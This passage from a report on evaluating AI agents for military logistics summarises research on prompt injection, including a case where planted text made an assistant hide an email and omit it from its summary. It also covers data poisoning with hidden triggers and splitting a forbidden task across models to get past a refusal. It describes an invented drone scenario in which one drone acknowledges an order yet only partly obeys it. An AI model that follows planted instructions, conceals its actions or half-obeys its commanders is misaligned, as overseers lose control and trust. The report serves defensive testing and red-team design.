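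Collecting data from the expected theatre before a war may also reduce the shift between test and theatre conditions. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels. Manson reports that one algorithm learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy remains disappointing and a splash of seawater on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. The brigade could do the equivalent by saving its real message traffic, including the late and garbled messages that staff usually tidy up before anyone reuses an exercise.

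The other is to adapt quickly on site. Whitworth described a field system that can learn a new recognition task in hours or days instead of months. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, the commander of the 4th Infantry Division said his soldiers had spent the previous week training models to recognise tanks. But retraining creates a new configuration that needs its own test, so a unit that can retrain in a day needs a test that is equally quick.

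### Whether general-purpose models cope better with novelty

Training one of Maven's narrow recognisers could take 10,000 labelled images. A general-purpose language model is trained on text about a vast range of subjects, including snow, jungles, damaged tanks and military deception, so fewer situations should be wholly unlike its training data. Staff can also correct it in words. If "open" on the brigade's road log now means open only to light vehicles, an officer can tell the agent so, whereas a narrow model would need new training data.

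Some evidence supports this optimism, including the resilience to broken tools and changed data formats that Rabanser and colleagues found. Col. Jeff Pickler, who commands an Army task force in Europe, described a more ambitious use of the Army's data-sorting tool. An AI could connect unrelated shipping reports, a local power cut and a fertiliser delivery, he said, and suggest that someone was fuelling missiles. Nobody could list such combinations in advance, so a system that spotted them would be handling real novelty. But a system that searches thousands of reports for hidden links will also find coincidences, and Pickler's example did not include a count of how often such connections turned out to be wrong. The Army was still testing the tool.

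*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large general-purpose models, warns, however, that they can still make unacceptable errors when conditions change. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark for invented facts, on which models gave made-up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, some models invented an answer up to 94% of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do much better, but this failure would be dangerous in a headquarters. The brigade could easily test for it by asking its agent to plan deliveries to 50 companies that do not exist and counting how often it does so.

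Broad training also protects an agent less against a change in what situations mean than against a change in how often they occur. The agent may know a lot about radio silence in general and still not know why a particular company has gone quiet tonight. If it guesses wrong, its fluent explanation could make the error harder to spot than a recogniser's wrong label.

General-purpose agents may lose less performance than narrow recognisers when the scenery or the format changes, but no public test appears to have compared the two on the same military job before and after a shift. The Maven figures don't settle the question either. Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that language models sped up the process around targeting in the Iran campaign but did not find targets in images. A brigade should therefore measure its own agent's performance under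 changed conditions and not assume that the agent's breadth will prevent a loss.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If testers can't cover every situation, software might at least warn the staff when the agent meets one the tests did not include. A common method of doing this, called out-of-distribution detection, turns each input into a set of numbers, measures how far it lies from the inputs in a reference collection, and raises an alarm if the distance is too great. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate programs wrapped around it. A brigade that uses a closed commercial model will usually need a separate program.

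A detector can use the test reports as its reference collection and compare each new report with them. Outsiders know what was in their own tests, but they rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't say what is unfamiliar to the model. The detector can warn the staff that the evidence behind the agent's approval may not cover a new report, though the agent may still handle that report well.

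Hodge and colleagues advise setting a required detection rate and false-alarm rate for the detector. Suppose four of the brigade's 200 daily proposals involve something new, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will raise about 23 alarms a day, of which three or four are real. The staff would have to check six or seven flagged proposals to find each new situation, and might start to ignore the alarms.

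A model can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues separate three kinds of input, using the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the approved conditions, a European sign may be approved but too rare in the training data, and a third sign is familiar but the model failed to learn it. A detector that measures only distance may miss the third sign because it looks ordinary.

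A distance detector would miss a good forgery for the same reason. If an enemy copies the brigade's report format, with plausible times and unit names, the false report will be close to thousands of real ones. The detector is much more likely to flag an honest report from a new ally who uses a different template.

Detectors depend on good data too. Hodge and colleagues describe a study of 20 detection methods whose performance fell clearly, and in ways that were hard to predict, when their training labels contained errors. Many of the methods could not distinguish familiar inputs that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. An agent may also receive reports that look normal individually but abnormal as a sequence. For example, it is routine for six companies to ask for fuel, but unusual for all six to ask within a minute and in identical words. The detector would have to examine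 the whole sequence as well as each message.

### Checking the agent's confidence

An agent could also help by stating how sure it is. If its confidence is well calibrated, about 90% of the proposals it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Testers check this by grouping proposals by stated confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. The Air Force recogniser was badly calibrated, with a gap of about 65 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

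An agent that is well calibrated in tests may not be when the mix of reports changes. Suppose the brigade agent recognises interrupted reports and lowers its confidence, but can't tell false reports from normal ones. In the tests, 96.6% of proposals based on normal-looking reports are right, so the testers adjust the agent to state 97% confidence in them. With the theatre's mix of reports, 20 of every 70 such proposals are based on false reports, which lowers the share that are right to 86.4%. The agent still states 97% confidence, although these proposals are four times as likely to be wrong as in the tests.

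The staff could correct the figure if they knew how many reports were false, but that is the same estimate they needed before. Verifying a stated confidence of 99% also takes about 300 independent proposals without an error, as does any other claim that the error rate is at most 1%. An agent that gives every proposal the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated on average, but that confidence doesn't help an officer decide which ones to check.

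### Choosing conditions by their importance

The most reliable way to improve the estimate is to run more test cases in the conditions that most affect the theatre error rate. If the brigade's testers have 300 cases and follow the test mix, only three will contain false reports, and their estimate of the theatre error rate will typically be off by about six percentage points through chance alone. If they instead run 100 cases in each condition and weight the results by the theatre mix, the typical chance error falls to about 1.7 points. Both figures assume that the cases are independent. The weighting is essential because the raw average of the 300 cases would be 19.3%, which is not the error rate in either the exercise or the theatre.

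Testers should consider how much harm an error could do in a given condition, as well as how often the condition occurs. The brigade may cross a defended river once in a campaign, but a wrong proposal that day could lead to more deaths than a month of misdirected rations. A condition like that should have its own test and threshold, since a good average across routine work could hide poor results in it.

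Some important conditions are hard to recreate. Hodge and colleagues note that data may be too expensive or dangerous to collect, and describe using generative models to produce rare examples. The brigade could have a language model write reports of a failed river crossing. But these reports would reflect the patterns that model learned, and might be unusually easy for an agent built on a similar model. Officers with experience of such operations should write some of the cases and check the rest.

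The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Three kinds of report, four kinds of terrain and three levels of tempo make 36 combinations, and testing 100 cases of each would require 3,600 cases. The testers will have to leave some combinations out or test them with fewer cases, and someone with operational knowledge has to choose which. If they test interrupted reports and mountain roads only separately, they won't know how the agent plans a delivery over a mountain pass when half the messages are missing.

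## Testing against an enemy who adapts

When failures occur at random, as when bad weather happens to coincide with a lost message, testers can average them because the past rate is a reasonable guide to the future one. That average is less reliable against an enemy, who can cause trouble at the worst moment and who looks for the inputs that the agent handles worst and then repeats them.

The brigade's three-condition estimate shows the difference. The agent's error rate on false reports was 40%. Suppose the testers had written ten kinds of false report, and the agent always fell for four of them and never for the other six. The 40% would be a correct average, but an enemy who discovered the four kinds would stop sending the others, and the error rate would rise to 100%. The brigade would then get 52 wrong proposals a day instead of 28, from the same agent and the same number of false reports.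 The enemy might also save the best forgery for an important operation, such as a river crossing.

For the same reason, passing a test against known attacks is weak evidence that a system will withstand the next one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. One model, trained to resist planted instructions, fell for 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how little computing power it would take. They conclude that a test of this kind can never prove a defence sound, and can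 at best show that capable people tried hard to break it and failed.

### False reports and spoofed sensors

Armies have always had to deal with decoys and false reports, but an agent can spread the damage further. One forged message that a bridge is open may shape the routes of eight companies within minutes. The agent also turns the false fact into a fluent plan, and an officer reading it may not notice that everything depends on one message. The agent's trajectory shows which proposals relied on the forgery, provided that the software keeps both the trajectory and the message. But the message may look ordinary until another source contradicts it.

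Spoofed sensors, such as a navigation receiver that picks up a false position signal, pose a similar problem. If an agent selects its own sources, the enemy can also jam an accurate radar, and the agent may then turn to a spoofed one. The usual signs of spoofing are disagreement between sensors and impossible movements, such as a truck that jumps three kilometres in a second. Staff need the raw readings as well as the agent's summary to find these signs.

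False information can also change how an agent interprets a genuine order. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) imagines eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false signs of a valuable target. Three accept the signs. The commander tells all eight to disregard the target. One of the three acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. An audit of the drones' sources then identifies the false feed. Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers, so they don't show how often this would happen.

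Sahoo also proposes a test for it, in which officers write typical orders and record what they mean by each. A red team (a group that plays the enemy) then surrounds the orders with false context, and testers compare the agent's interpretation with the recorded meaning. The brigade could try this with an order such as "keep the bridge companies supplied", preceded by a forged report that the bridge has fallen.

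### Instructions hidden in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The nearest military equivalent is a forged order, but an injection doesn't have to look as if it came from a commander. It can sit in a web page, a captured manual or the remarks box of a fuel report. An officer who found an instruction there would ignore it or report it. To a language model, as Richard and colleagues point out, the same text can be both data and instruction, so checking a message's format or range of values can't show that it is harmless.

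Two large public contests have measured how well such attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, in which almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made by talking to the agent directly. When the organisers later tried some of the best attacks on 19 models, most agents broke the rules in nearly every job within 10 to 100 attempts.

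The second contest covered only indirect attacks and usually required the agent to hide what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than in the first contest, but the tasks and the ways of counting differed, so the drop doesn't show that agents became safer.

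In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing message led the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, which otherwise looked normal. Planted text could make the hypothetical brigade agent drop a company's ammunition request in the same way. The text would remain in the inbox and the trajectory would show what the agent did with the request, but an officer who read only the day's proposals would see nothing wrong.

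At a success rate of 0.5%, an enemy would need about 140 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and an agent may read far more than 140 messages a day. The actual successes were less evenly spread, and attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. But across all the models, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

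An attack that has worked once can work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the Anthropic and OpenAI models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded. An enemy might therefore fail hundreds of times, find one attack that works, and then succeed with it about half the time. The overall success rate in a contest doesn't show this, because it includes all the failures before that discovery.

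An enemy doesn't need access to the brigade's agent to make that discovery. The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attackers could practise on a commercial model and use the attacks that worked against a military agent built on a different one. But none of the attacks that had beaten a much weaker model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Opus 4.5, so a tester who had tried only those would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score.

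The contest gave the attackers some advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adjust their text over several turns.

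The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. In the rerun, 16% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a brigade can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better, because the link between the models' scores on a science test and their resistance was weak and not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

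### Poisoned data and memory

An enemy can also attack an agent before it reaches the brigade, by contaminating the examples from which its model learns. This is called data poisoning, and it can make the model make systematic mistakes or give it a hidden weakness. An inspector can find sabotage in an engine by taking it apart, but nobody can yet inspect a large model as thoroughly.

A poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the phrase occurs in one report in 100,000, a test with 3,000 ordinary reports has about a 3% chance of including it. Until the phrase appears, the only traces of the poisoning are in the training data and the model's internal numbers, so the brigade's logs won't reveal it. Retraining the agent on saved real message traffic gives the enemy another way to poison it, because that traffic may include messages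 the enemy forged.

Poisoned memory is easier to produce and to find. The agent reads a false report that a road is clear and writes "road clear" in its notes. The staff later discover that the report was forged and delete it, but the note remains and still influences proposals. Paper logs can preserve a rumour in the same way, though an officer might remember where it came from. If every note includes its source and date, the staff can search for those based on the deleted report. Otherwise, they may have to discard the whole memory.

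### Captured devices and the supply chain

If the enemy captures a terminal with an agent on it, the brigade should assume that the enemy knows the agent well. Besides the codes that a lost radio would expose, the terminal may contain the agent's instructions, its notes and examples of the messages it accepts. If the model runs on the device itself, the enemy can practise on it thousands of times in private. The brigade's network log may show an odd time or place when the enemy uses the captured account, but it won't show the private practice.

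An agent's supply chain includes the model, software libraries, connected tools and every update to them. Counterfeit parts are an old worry, but changing a few lines of instructions can alter an agent's behaviour across all its tasks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cites xAI's Grok model, which praised Hitler after the company updated its instructions. xAI made that change itself, but Khlaaf warns that adversaries could also tamper with models.

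Khlaaf also argues that commercial models are a much greater security threat than purpose-built military ones. The contest results give one reason to take this seriously, since anyone can practise attacking a commercial model, but the contest didn't include a purpose-built military model for comparison.

Comparing the installed files with those the testers approved can reveal tampering, but a brigade that reaches its model through a vendor's server may have no files to compare. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would accompany each model and list its origins, training data, third-party components, software libraries and security test results. This would help a buyer find every system that contains a component later discovered to be compromised, but it would not reveal tampering that the supplier had missed.

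### Running the test

The Pentagon's rules do not ensure that operational tests include such attacks. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, found that neither the department's test manual nor the security provisions of the 2026 defence authorisation act require red-teaming as a formal phase of testing a model. The act requires a security framework for AI, but that framework is separate from the test process. An agent could therefore perform well in every required test and still be easy to attack. Courtney wants every AI programme to have to pass adversarial testing before it can proceed.

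The red team should be independent of the vendor, because the vendor's engineers may test mainly the attacks they already had in mind. Khlaaf calls independent assessment a core requirement for military systems and has criticised the Pentagon for halving its operational test office. A smaller office will find it harder to supply red teams as the number of agents grows.

Before the test begins, the team should state what the imagined attacker knows and can do. Nasr and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. The invented brigade might test three attackers:

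| Attacker | Knowledge | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The brigade uses an agent | Send false reports and plant documents |
| Enemy with a captured terminal | Message formats, tools, instructions and notes | The same, plus unlimited practice on a copy |
| Insider | The full design, including defences | The same, plus changes to one data source |

Each attacker also needs a budget, say five people for four weeks. The brigade can then report that five people with a captured terminal spent four weeks trying to get the agent to propose a route over a mined bridge, and failed. It should not turn this result into a probability, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of the enemy's. The rule for random trials, which would put the upper limit on the attack's success rate at about 0.15% after 2,000 failed attempts, therefore doesn't apply.

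Testers should use both human and automated attacks. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human contest collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison was uneven because more than 500 people took part in the contest. Today's AI systems are also probably better attackers than the software of 2025. Still, a brigade that relied on that software alone would have found no working attack in nearly a third of these cases, although people found one in each.

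The team also has to attack the assembled system, including the agent's notes, its tools and the officers who read its proposals. Tests of single models are not enough, as the experiment on combined models mentioned earlier shows. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to get models to write code with a deliberate security flaw. The stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, refused, and the weaker one, Llama 2 70B, usually lacked the skill. The researchers reached the 43% success rate by giving the harmless, difficult part of the job to Claude 3 Opus and the harmful, easy part to Llama 2 70B. Either model alone succeeded about 3% of the time at most.

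The size of the gain depended on which models were paired. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus. The study used invented programming problems, with GPT-4 as the judge, and all of these models are long out of date. The study also concerns people who combine models on purpose, so it is not evidence that a brigade's agents working together will produce something harmful by accident. Red teams can learn from it that an attacker may split a forbidden task into requests that each look innocent and send them to different agents.

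The team should try each promising attack several times. If an attack works 30% of the time and the team tries it once, there is a 70% chance that the team will discard it as a failure. With ten tries, the chance of missing it falls to about 3%. The team should also record attacks that fooled the agent but not the officer, since the officer may be less alert on another night.

Any configuration change requires another test, and changes may come quickly. Courtney reports that the defense secretary, in a January 2026 memorandum, called for vendors' latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release. A four-week red-team test would take nearly all of that time. The brigade could rerun its stored attacks overnight, reject a new model if they succeed, and give the human team the remaining weeks to invent new ones. The stored attacks alone would not be enough, as the failure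 of the Qwen attacks against Opus 4.5 showed.

### The evaluation system the Pentagon sought

On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common test system called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes two parts. One is a harness, software that connects to any vendor's AI, runs tests and scores the results. The other is a set of government benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work.

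Officials wanted the harness to run on air-gapped networks, simulate degraded communications and automatically attack the AI with known types of hostile input. It would also test whether people and AI working together achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks also had to resist gaming, so that a vendor could not simply train its model to pass, and had to use open models to set a fair baseline.

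Companies had until 24 March to reply. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a winner, and no test results are public.

The design would meet several of the needs described here, especially for quick, repeatable tests of each new model that do not depend on the vendor. Its automated attacks would be most useful for catching old weaknesses that return after an update. But a shared library of attacks is fixed, and the 12 broken defences show that a system can score well against fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. The published accounts do not mention a human team to invent new attacks, so a brigade would probably have to arrange for one separately.

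### How far the defences help

One defence against injection is to have the model distinguish data from instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested two simple versions, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Separate programs that screen incoming text did little better. Adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block legitimate messages. The researchers still consider such filters useful against crude attacks.

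A stronger approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the software that chooses actions. In the brigade, one model with no tools could read each report and fill in a form with the unit, place, time and fuel level, and the planning agent would see only the form. A hidden instruction could then reach the planner only if the form had a box for free text. Without that box, however, the planner would lose useful remarks, such as a driver's comment that an open bridge sways under heavy trucks. A false fuel level would still reach the planner, because filling in the form does not check whether the report is true.

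Dziemian and colleagues recommend broadly similar designs. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on prompts, training, filters or secret checks, so their results are not evidence that isolation fails. A brigade would still need its red team to attack the finished version, since a small convenience such as the free-text box can undo the isolation.

Limited permissions reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. The invented brigade agent has no connection to the system that carries orders, so an injection can't make it issue an order. An injection can still make the agent write a bad proposal, and permissions can't prevent that without stopping the agent from doing its job. In the 2026 contest, the organisers chose harmful actions that were close to an agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read.

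Corroboration helps against lies as well as injections. If 20% of reports are false and the agent requires two independent reports that agree, both will be false at most about 4% of the time. But if the enemy controls the channel that carries both reports, the figure stays at 20%. Two reports may also look independent when both repeat the same forged message.

Waiting for a second source causes delay. If a tenth of urgent supply requests have only one source, an agent that always waits for another can't meet the brigade's claim that 95 in 100 lead to a workable proposal within 15 minutes. The brigade could require a second source for reports about bridges and troop movements but not for ration requests. An enemy who learned this rule would forge ration requests, which would do less harm than false reports about bridges or troop movements.

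### Comparing the agent with the staff

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that enemies deceive people too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to mislead German commanders about where they would land in France. Staff officers get tired and may believe a report because it fits their existing plan. An agent can compare every new report with hundreds of others at any hour. If it is fooled less often than the staff would be, a long list of successful attacks is no reason to reject it.

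The agent's weaknesses are different, though, and more uniform. A false report that fools one staff might not fool the next, but every copy of an agent is likely to have the same blind spot. In the 2026 contest, variations on a single attack template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. An enemy who found a similar template could use it against every brigade at once.

A comparison of the staff with and without the agent is fair only if the red team can design its attacks for each. Suppose the team sends 40 forged reports. The staff accept 12 when working alone and eight with the agent's help. The team then switches to 40 attacks designed for the agent, and 15 succeed. On these invented figures, the agent makes the brigade safer against an enemy who doesn't know about it but less safe against one who does. The fielding authority should give more weight to the second result, because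 an enemy is likely to learn about the agent eventually.

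## Running the agent on field hardware and broken networks

An agent can pass every test described so far and still not run where the brigade needs it. Testers usually work with a large model in a data centre, while a forward headquarters has a few computers in vehicles or tents, a generator and a network link that may drop. Engineers can adapt the agent to these conditions by choosing a smaller model, compressing the original, copying data onto local disks or accepting interruptions, but each of these changes produces a configuration that nobody has tested.

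### Why the model has to shrink

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. At the usual 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes of memory. That is more than twice the 64 gigabytes in the larger version of the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots and vehicles.

The brigade also may not be able to get a copy of the model it tested. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limits the company's classified work to the cloud and excludes edge devices, the computers on or near the soldiers and vehicles that use them. A brigade that wants a model on its own hardware will usually need an open-weight one, whose developer lets others download the weights. It may therefore switch to a different model before compressing it.

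Units also have to carry and power their equipment. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that scouts at an Army exercise in July 2026 tried to carry one drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post, and were so exhausted that they settled on two batteries. A computer for a company on foot would compete for the same space. A brigade headquarters moves by vehicle and has more room, but it still has to pack up quickly.

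A remote model avoids most of that weight but depends on bandwidth. A typed request is tiny, but two gigabytes of new map images would take more than four hours to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, so the brigade needs local copies of its bulky data. Transmitting can also be dangerous. In Ukraine, even a very small signal can lead to an attack on a unit within minutes (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

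### What compression costs

The usual method of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one. If a weight is 0.137 and the nearest values are 0.12 and 0.16, the compressed model uses 0.12. One such error has little effect, but billions of them can change which word or tool the model chooses when two options are close. Including overhead for scaling factors, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks to about 40 gigabytes and fits on the Jetson.

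Compression often has little effect on final scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) ran four programming agents on 115 contest problems, three times each, with and without 4-bit compression, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The largest drop was from 13.9% to 10.7%. The problems were hard and the agents solved few of them, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

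Compression did change how the agents worked. The smallest one originally solved 17 problems at the first attempt and 10 after running its code and revising it. With one method of compression, it solved none at the first attempt and 25 after revision. That would make little difference in an office, but a bad connection to its tools will hamper an agent more if it needs more tool calls to reach the same answer.

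*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger hidden problem in simulated customer service. With 4-bit weights, the share of one model's tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Its success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per task. A brigade with a 15-minute limit and a jammed link doesn't have time for ten retries, and when the scores were recalculated with only two failures allowed, the compressed model was almost 17 points worse.

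That was the worst of ten combinations of model and task, and only one other showed a significant rise in errors. Compression mostly multiplied the mistakes a model already made, so models that rarely named a wrong tool at full precision still rarely did so after compression. Eight-bit compression added almost no errors. Repeating the list of tools after each failed call and asking the agent to correct itself reduced the 38.3% to 2.9%. The brigade's testers should therefore count a model's wrong tool calls at full precision before compressing it, and treat a high count as a warning.

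A dropped link looks much like a broken tool to an agent. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, made tools fail temporarily and compared how 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models recovered. Neither version was consistently better. On tasks that both versions of one model could do when the tools worked, the 8-bit version recovered 50 percentage points less often than the 4-bit version under one set of instructions and 35 points more often under another. For the other model, a stricter rule about answer format reversed one of the comparisons. A vendor's recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will recover under different instructions, and the brigade has to test the agent with the instructions it will use.

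Compressing a model can change its safety behaviour without lowering its quality scores. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six models. Nine of them kept or improved their quality scores but refused harmful requests 12 to 68 points less often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit version of one model complied with fewer prompts designed to get round its safeguards (34.8%, against 45.0% for the original), but also refused more harmless requests worded like attacks. A second model became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the researchers had started for it. Another common 4-bit format changed neither model's behaviour.

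A buyer therefore can't tell from "4-bit" on a product sheet how the model will behave, and Kaya concludes that each compressed build needs to be compared with its original. These safety studies covered models of 7 billion weights or fewer, and compression may affect larger ones less. They also measured refusals, which are not the brigade's main worry. The brigade would have to test separately whether compression makes an agent less likely to obey a prohibition or to admit that it has no workable proposal.

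### Heat

A model that fits in memory may still slow down once the computer gets hot. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model continuously for two and a half hours on a Jetson computer in a 48°C chamber. After 22 minutes the chip approached its temperature limit and began to slow down. From 45 minutes onwards, the wait for the first word of an answer was 2.43 times as long as before, and each later word took 11% longer. The computer returned to full speed only after a restart.

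Suppose the invented brigade agent needs 80 model calls to prepare a proposal, and each call takes three seconds to start and another five to finish. The job would take about 11 minutes. The slowdown that Lu and colleagues measured, which a ten-minute demonstration would not have revealed, would raise that to about 17 minutes. The answers would be no worse, but the proposal would take longer than the 15 minutes the brigade claimed.

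The choice of chip strongly affects whether a device can sustain its speed. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a small single-board computer running a model on its main processor began to slow after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its output speed. A dedicated AI chip doing the same work under the same conditions stayed about 30 degrees cooler and kept its speed.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

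The largest recent public test of such equipment in the field was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day Army exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. It focused on Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new software base, and the computers and radios that go with it. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports about 10,000 participants from five countries and more than 90 technologies. The 4th Infantry Division sent a little over 8,500 of the participants, and the total also included allies and companies, though some accounts attribute all 10,000 to the division.

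The test was demanding. The enemy was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, known as Blackhorse, which plays that role full-time. In an earlier exercise, one of the division's own battalions had played the enemy (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how simulators represented neighbouring divisions and sent messages across the network, so that staff could increase traffic without fielding more troops. More than 100 assessors recorded the results. The Army also kept vendors out of the training area so that soldiers had to fix problems themselves, but this made it harder to tell a faulty machine from an untrained user.

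The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, was most pleased with the shared picture of where his soldiers were and where the enemy seemed to be. He said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* that it helped the division direct fire and move forces faster. Soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) also found the location tracking and some of the AI-backed applications useful.

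The same soldiers described overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection faults and applications that lacked some of the data they needed. According to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), some satellite terminals overheated in temperatures above 100°F (38°C) and passed less data until soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas. An Army official argued for trying such fixes before spending "quadruple the cost" on special equipment. That approach is sensible for an antenna, which soldiers can see and touch, but an agent missing a third of its data may appear to be working normally.

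The enemy used jammers, which disrupted drone video until the operators flew the drones higher. But the exercise did not cover every kind of network failure. The officer in charge of the simulations told Borgeson that the Army was still developing its ability to simulate complex network degradation and hoped to have a fuller model by the next experiment.

On 29 July, as the exercise ended, the Army announced that the system was ready to scale. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Gen. Christopher LaNeve said the Army would abandon any product that didn't perform as advertised, though officials named none. By September, III Armored Corps was receiving the communications equipment and computers without the data and application layers. Lawrence reports that I Corps was to get all four layers, starting with software in October. The Army's test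 command had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked after the exercise, so outsiders can't compare the decision with the measurements.

Project Convergence tested a command network that included AI applications, but it was not a controlled trial of general-purpose agents. The public accounts give no error rates for the applications and do not compare staff working with and without them. COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that uses generative AI to produce courses of action, was also at Fort Irwin, but DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports only the tool's aims. The exercise provides good evidence of the heat, network gaps and faults an agent would face, but almost no evidence of how well it would cope with them.

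### When the link drops in the middle of a task

Some of the drones at Fort Irwin had a simple rule to fly home if they lost their connection. Under an equally simple rule in the draft mission envelope, the invented brigade agent stops making proposals when it can't reach all four of its data systems. That is safe, but it might leave the staff without help for much of a battle. Letting the agent continue on local copies of the data requires more careful rules.

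The copies start to go out of date at once. If the link drops at 06:00 and engineers close a bridge at 07:10, the local log will still list the bridge as open, and the route check will miss the closure. The brigade could give each kind of data an expiry time, perhaps a month for maps, six hours for fuel reports and one hour for bridges. Until a figure expires, the agent should work with a range instead of the last known number. A company that had 9,000 litres of fuel at 06:00 and burns between 300 and 900 litres an hour will have between 3,600 and 7,200 at noon. The agent should flag any plan that works only at the upper end of that range.

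The link may also fail halfway through an action. Suppose the agent sends a proposal for a fuel delivery to the officers' list, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent sends it again, the officer may see two deliveries and approve both, but if it doesn't, the fuel may never be delivered. Engineers solved this long ago in banking and online shopping by giving every action a unique number, so that the receiving software can discard repeats. Proposals that depend on each other, such as releasing trucks from one company and sending them to another, should appear on the list only when all of them have arrived.

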